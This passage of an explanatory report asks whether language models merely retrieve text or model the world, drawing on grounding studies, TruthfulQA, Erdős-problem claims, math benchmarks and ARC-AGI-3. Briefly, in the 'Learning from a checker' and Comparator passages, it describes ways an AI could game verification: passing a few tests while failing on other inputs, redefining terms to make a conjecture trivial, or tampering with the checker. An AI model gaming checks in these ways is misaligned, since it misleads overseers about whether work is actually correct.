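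The examples determined the city without naming it, much as the rules of chess determine the best moves without stating them. A model may therefore learn a fact even if every sentence stating it is deleted from the training data. Treutlein and colleagues ran the experiment partly because developers might try to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by deleting the text that states it.

### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

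Colours and cities are favourable cases for learning from text, because people write about how colours compare and where places are. Much of what people know about a flower or a hammer comes from handling it. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared language models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from thousands of people, taken from two existing collections. The ratings measure, for example, how pleasant each thing is, how strongly people experience it through smell, or how much it involves movements of the hand or foot. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, according to an announcement by PolyU (2025), the Hong Kong university where several of the researchers work.

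The models agreed with people most on features that do not depend on the senses or the body, such as pleasantness, less on sensory features, and least on movement. Models also trained on images agreed more with people on visual features. These results roughly fit the octopus argument, although the earlier results on colour show that models can learn some sensory knowledge from text.

These ratings are reports of human experience, so a low score does not always mean a model lacks a fact about the world. A model might have learned that people kick footballs and still misjudge how strongly they associate a ball with the foot. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which training a model on some of the human ratings substantially improved its other ratings. The model may already have had much of the relevant information and needed to learn how people use the scale, or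 the new ratings may have supplied information it lacked.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) found a related difference between models' internal features and their answers. When researchers asked 21 models to list properties of abstract concepts, the answers differed greatly and consistently from those of people, who tend to mention bodily feelings and social situations. Yet the researchers found features related to the senses, internal states and social life inside Gemma, a family of models from Google.

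Adding images does not reliably help either. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) tested models on contrasts between sensory qualities. Models trained on images and text did about as well as the corresponding text-only models, or worse. Most scores were between 50 and 70 per cent, and BERT, the early text-only model, scored highest at 72 per cent. This does not contradict Xu and colleagues' result, since the tasks were different. But Xu and colleagues compared existing models that differed in more than their access to images, so their result cannot show how much of the improvement came from the images.

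### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth also learn a good deal about colour from other people's words. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many know red is closer to orange than to green, and that they can reason about the causes of an object's colour. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes a study in which blind and sighted adults gave almost identical judgments of the similarity in meaning between visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse".

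Their knowledge of particular objects is patchier. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites a study in which all but a few blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but as a group the blind participants did not use colour to sort them. In another study, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. Reporting bias could explain such gaps, because people remark on the size of elephants but have little reason to compare a bear with a cow.

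Blind and sighted people also agree more about objects whose colour has a purpose. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* gives stop signs as an example. Someone who knows what a stop sign is for can work out that it should be easy to notice and that all stop signs should look alike. The colour of an ordinary household object often has no purpose, so a blind person can only learn it by being told.

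This is good evidence that a person can learn how colours relate, and reason about them, without seeing any, but it does not show that a language model can do the same from text. Blind people touch and hear the objects that others describe, ask questions, and live among the people whose words they are learning, while the octopus does none of these things. The comparison does rule out one argument against language models, that nobody could grasp anything about colour without having seen it.

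### Popular misconceptions

Text contains falsehoods as well as gaps. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA*, a test of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. One asks what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, and a popular but unsupported answer is that they get arthritis. The best model they tested was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same kind, which is the opposite of the usual effect of size and of the later result on bananas.

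Training to predict text can produce this result directly. If most of the relevant passages repeat a myth, a model that predicts the next word well will give more weight to the myth, and larger models usually predict better. Choosing the most probable answer does not remove the error, because most of the passages share it, just as many chess players make the same blunders. Lin, Hilton and Evans chose many of their questions because GPT-3 had got similar ones wrong, so the scores show that models repeated misconceptions but not how often they did so in ordinary use.

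The trend with size ended when developers changed the training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired people to write good answers for GPT-3 to imitate and to rank the answers it produced. They trained a second network to predict the rankings, then adjusted GPT-3 so that its answers would rank higher. On TruthfulQA, the resulting model gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test after learning to predict text, but much better after further training on human feedback.

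The improvement thus drew on people's judgments about which answers were good, as well as the original text. These judgments did not have to supply the facts, because the internet already contains both the myth about knuckles and its correction. But training a model only to predict text does not make it favour the correction when the myth is more common. A few thousand rankings can teach it to answer like a careful reference work, which may also help with misconceptions that none of the raters considered. If the raters share a misconception, however, the same training will reward answers that repeat it.

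TruthfulQA is a poor test of the newest models because its questions and correct answers have been online since 2021, so a high score today could come from data leakage. Newer tests check whether a model applies common knowledge that the question doesn't mention. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models everyday problems that contain a trap. The title question is an example. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed, even if the car wash is close enough that walking may sound sensible.

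All the models were vulnerable to some extent, and they did worse when the problem contained more irrelevant numbers, which led them to calculate. Some recognised the obstacle and still gave an answer that ignored it. The researchers looked more closely at cases where a model had gone along with a misleading request, and could often get it to state the missing fact by asking in a different way. In these cases the models had learned the fact and failed to use it, so reporting bias does not explain the error, even though nobody needs to write that a car wash requires a car.

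## Claims that a model found something new

The car wash problem catches models that have learned a fact and fail to use it. The opposite case is a correct answer that appears nowhere in the training data, which would be strong evidence against retrieval. Checking such a claim involves four questions:

1. Had anyone published the answer before the model's training cutoff, the date on which its training data ends?
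2. Did the prompt, or any document the model could consult, contain the answer?
3. Does the answer follow from known work by a small step?
4. Who confirmed that it is correct, and how?

A model that produces a known result may have worked it out again rather than looked it up. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies, therefore separates rediscoveries of known results from literature searches and from results that it presents as novel. A rediscovery is still weak evidence that the model worked the result out, because the model may have seen the original.

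Most recent claims come from mathematics, where a proof can answer the fourth question without an experiment. Many concern problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), some famous and some almost forgotten. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), it listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved.

### Ten old solutions announced as new

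In October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had dealt with ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president of science, then claimed that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom, whose website listed the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. The Decoder reported that Weil deleted his post.

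The claim fails on the first question. GPT-5 had literally done retrieval, though of a useful kind. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes how the model searches by concept instead of wording, so it can find forgotten results that another discipline states in different terms, many of which a keyword search would miss. The episode also shows that a list of open problems is itself an imperfect record, so an answer missing from it is not necessarily new.

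### A conjecture about sets of numbers

A stronger claim followed in 2026. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt and received a solution to Erdős problem 1196. The problem is about primitive sets, in which no number divides another. The set 4, 6, 9 is primitive, but 4, 6, 12 is not, because 4 divides 12. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured in 1966 that if every number in a primitive set is larger than x, the sum of 1/(a log a) over all numbers a in the set is at most 1 plus an amount that approaches zero as x grows.

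heise online's *Creative solution* explains the idea behind the proof. The model treated a whole number as the start of a random process that removes its prime factors bit by bit. From 12, one path goes to 6, then 3, then 1, and another goes to 4, then 2, then 1. This is a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the current position. Every number on a path divides the numbers before it, so a path can meet at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of meeting the different members therefore add up to at most 1, which is the kind of limit that the conjecture needs.

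Markov chains and prime factors are both standard textbook topics, but the connection between them seems to be new. The Fields medalist Terence Tao said that the proof revealed a closer link between the two subjects than earlier work had. Tao, Price and others later used the method to prove several related results, and they wrote that researchers seem to have overlooked it since a 1935 paper by Erdős. This is good evidence that the proof was more than a small step. It is not evidence that other AI proofs are equally original, and Scientific American adds that many AI solutions to Erdős problems had turned out to be less original than they first appeared.

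### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Successes that companies choose to announce are a poor guide to what a model can usually do. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists the reasons, most of them taken from a lecture by Tao. Nobody reports the failures, the cost is often secret, human experts may have steered the model, and it is often unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature. For the benchmark, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and difficult. A solution to any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

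Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no human help or internet access, but they could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, problems 74 and 126. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

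Problem 74 is about graphs, which are collections of dots, some of them joined by lines. Each dot gets a colour, and any two joined dots must have different colours. A square needs two colours and a triangle needs three. Two colours are enough exactly when the graph has no loop with an odd number of lines. An infinite graph is nearly two-colourable if removing at most f(n) lines is enough to make any part of it with n dots two-colourable, where f(n) grows slowly. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f(n) grew.

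Astra proved the opposite. If f(n) grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is enough to prove this for finite graphs, because a standard result extends it to infinite ones.
2. Remove a few lines at a time, so that each stage destroys longer odd loops than the last.
3. Eventually no odd loops remain, and two colours are enough.
4. Put the lines back in reverse order. Each stage returns only a few, so it is possible to repair the clashes with a third colour while keeping tight control of where that colour appears.

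The solution took 15 hours and cost $218. Every solution had to be written in Lean, a programming language in which a proof consists of steps so small that a computer can check each one. A separate program called Comparator accepted Astra's proof only if it proved the exact conjecture given in a trusted Lean statement, used only Lean's standard axioms, and passed a fresh check by Lean's core program, the kernel. Astra worked in a different container from the checker, so it could not tamper with the result.

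The trusted statement could still be wrong. Writing about an earlier set of results, SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that Lean checks whether a proof works, but a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. For this benchmark, 50 of the statements came from Google DeepMind's public library of formal conjectures. Software translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed them.

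The first two questions also have good answers here. No proof of any of the conjectures was known in August 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives June 2026 as the latest published cutoff of any model tested by the end of October, before any of the solutions. A paper with an earlier proof could still have been overlooked, as happened in October 2025, but this is less likely for problems that many mathematicians have studied for decades.

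Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, counting both the official run and extra runs outside the test. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments among the six solutions, and another three among four proofs of problem 126. A system reciting one stored proof should produce much the same argument each time. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, Astra also solved three more conjectures but none of the other 63. Its ability was therefore real but far from reliable, though the test may understate it because a model can find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean.

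### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

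Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of the 719 manuscripts, or about 42 per cent, came with a machine-checked proof of their main result. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third of the results did, which may reflect a different way of counting. OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs as it obtained them and warned that results without one could contain errors.

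Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others the next day because of a sign error, which is why later counts give 719. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs.

Mathematicians' reactions varied widely. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects several:

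- Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought that some of the unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.
- Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University considered some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.
- Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.
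- Michael Douglas of Harvard said that the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

The best-known claim concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the primes. The Riemann hypothesis, unproved since 1859, implies that no zero has a real part above 1/2. The model produced a purported proof that none has a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who proved this would instantly win a Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

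How the model got these results is harder to establish than whether they are right. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts, so outsiders cannot fully determine what the model received. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating that account as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

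Bloom's list helps to fill this gap. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of his 68 conjectures, many of them in OpenAI's release. Bloom chose the conjectures before the release, without knowing which ones the model could solve, so, at least for these problems, OpenAI could not have picked easy questions afterwards and called them important.

### What a checked proof leaves open

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published in September as a paper and a Lean proof, shows that even a machine-checked result can be unclear. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different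 one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

Infobae reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, also alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Checking the proof in Lean cannot settle the dispute, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it. If the allegation were true, the result could be correct and previously unpublished but still come largely from someone else's notes.

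A company can also announce more than its formal proof establishes. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, and that this was part of another famous prize problem. A group of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a highly critical blog post, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem excludes that form unless the proof also establishes further properties. If so, the proof may be correct but solve an easier problem than the announcement suggested.

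### An enzyme system and four years of research

Claims of discovery in biology are harder to check, because confirming one takes laboratory work instead of a few minutes on a computer. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times. The group's account changes how much credit the model deserves.

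The two accounts are compatible, since "helped to discover" does not specify who contributed which idea, but they support different conclusions about retrieval. If the group's findings already identified the system and what it does, Claude could have put together an answer from the material it was given. If the findings were measurements that nobody had explained, Claude may have supplied the explanation. A search of published papers cannot distinguish these cases, because it would miss unpublished findings. Distinguishing them would require a dated record of what the researchers had concluded before they consulted Claude, and of everything Claude received.

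Whether the system does what the discoverers say is a separate question. Activity in a test tube would not settle it, as the failed prediction for the bacterial protein YciO shows.

### Learning from a checker

The second step of the argument from imperfect records assumes that a system learns about its domain only through the record. That is roughly true of a network trained only to predict text, but reinforcement learning can make it false. During this training, the system produces answers and receives a score for each, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Scores from human raters are another record, but scores from a proof checker, or from running a program the system wrote, depend on whether the answer works.

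Suppose no document gives the factors of 8,051. A network can propose pairs of numbers, and a program can multiply each pair and reject the wrong ones until the network tries 83 and 97. Training on that success teaches the network something no document stated. After many thousands of similar problems, it may also learn search methods that no text describes.

A checker can also expose errors in published mathematics. If many papers repeat a false step, a network trained on them will tend to repeat it, but Lean will reject any proof that depends on it. Quanta Magazine reports that the company Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, into Lean. In doing so, the company says, it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

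The information a checker adds depends on the domain. In mathematics, Lean only makes usable what the axioms already imply, much as computation does with the rules of chess. An experiment on an enzyme can add more, because it can reveal facts that no existing document implies.

Learning this way can be slow. The verdict on one attempt carries at most 1 bit of information. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the average is

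H(0.001) = −0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits.

A network learns almost nothing if all its attempts are rejected, so it needs many plausible ideas to start with. These usually come from the record.

The checker must also be hard to fool. A program can pass a few tests and fail on every other input, and training would still reward it. Comparator guards against similar tricks in Lean, such as redefining a term in the conjecture to make the statement trivially true.

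e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* points out that verified proofs can then serve as training data for later models. Unlike enzyme labels, these proofs pass through a checker that removes invalid ones before they spread, though it does not remove dull or unreadable ones.

A system can use a checker while it answers as well as during training. In the Erdős benchmark, Astra had its own copy of Lean and could test drafts for hours before submitting one. Kambhampati, who described language models as approximate retrieval, recommended this kind of setup, in which a model suggests ideas and separate software verifies them. He could therefore accept Astra's proofs without changing his mind about the network. But there are far too many possible proofs for a system to find a correct one within a $300 budget by checking poor guesses. The network must have proposed steps that were likely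 to be useful, and the benchmark does not show how it chose them.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is another test of learning from direct experience. Its small computer games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The test games are not public, so a model is unlikely to have stored their solutions, although its training data may have included similar games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent.

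*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for the model from the same day in September. It scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and sends its moves back to the game. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models, while the other uses features OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model during a long game. The foundation considers the lower score the fair one for comparing models.

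The model was the same for both scores, so the gap between them came from the surrounding software. The gap suggests that many of Astra's failures with the standard harness came from losing track of earlier observations, not from an inability to work out the rules. Both scores are hard to explain as retrieval of stored solutions. But they do not show how Astra represented each game, and general habits for exploring games might explain part of its success.

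### Whether recombination is retrieval

Someone who thinks language models only retrieve can accept all of these results and reply that the models recombined known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom take this possibility seriously. They cite Tao's description of a spectrum, from reproducing a published solution to combining known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They also warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method, a change everyone had missed.

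One of Astra's proofs from the extra runs is a good example because it is short enough to outline. A tree is a connected graph without loops. The Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, is that a graph with n dots and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines must contain every tree with k dots, if n is at least k. For example, the tree made of two lines that meet at a dot has k = 3, so the threshold for a graph with ten dots is five lines. Five lines can join the ten dots in separate pairs, but a sixth must share a dot with another line, which forms the tree.

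To prove the general statement, Astra counted one thing in two ways. Put the n dots in some order, and mark any later dot that a line joins to the first. For a graph with m lines, the number of ways to choose an order and a marked dot is exactly

2m(n − 1)!,

where (n − 1)! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Astra then showed, by building up the tree step by step, that if the graph does not contain the tree, this number is at most

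(k − 2)n!.

Since n! = n(n − 1)!, combining the two expressions gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. So a graph with more lines than that must contain the tree.

None of the ingredients is new. Counting one thing in two ways is among the oldest methods in this part of mathematics, and building up a case step by step is older still. But the hard part was deciding what to count, and specialists who had known these ingredients for more than sixty years had proved only special cases of the conjecture.

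If recombining known parts counts as retrieval, most human discoveries are retrieval too. Greek geometers had studied the ellipse nearly two thousand years before Kepler, and he relied on another astronomer's measurements of the planets. He discovered that the curve fitted the measurements. A definition of retrieval that includes this discovery is too broad to distinguish a lookup table from a model of the domain.

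An unprecedented answer does not prove that a system has a world model, because a program can also find new answers by trying many combinations while a checker rejects the bad ones. The parts of a proof do not show whether this happened, so researchers would have to examine how the system chose them. They could, for example, alter a conjecture slightly so that one step of the proof fails, then see whether the system finds and repairs that step or repeats the original argument. They could also change the network's internal activity while it works, as researchers did with Othello-GPT.

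Solving problems is also only part of what mathematicians do. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds crucial lemmas, the intermediate results on which a proof depends, harder to come up with than to prove. Their benchmark supplies the questions, so it cannot test whether a model would have thought of them. OpenAI's release may contain some evidence on this. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in the manuscripts were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed the questions itself, but OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked.
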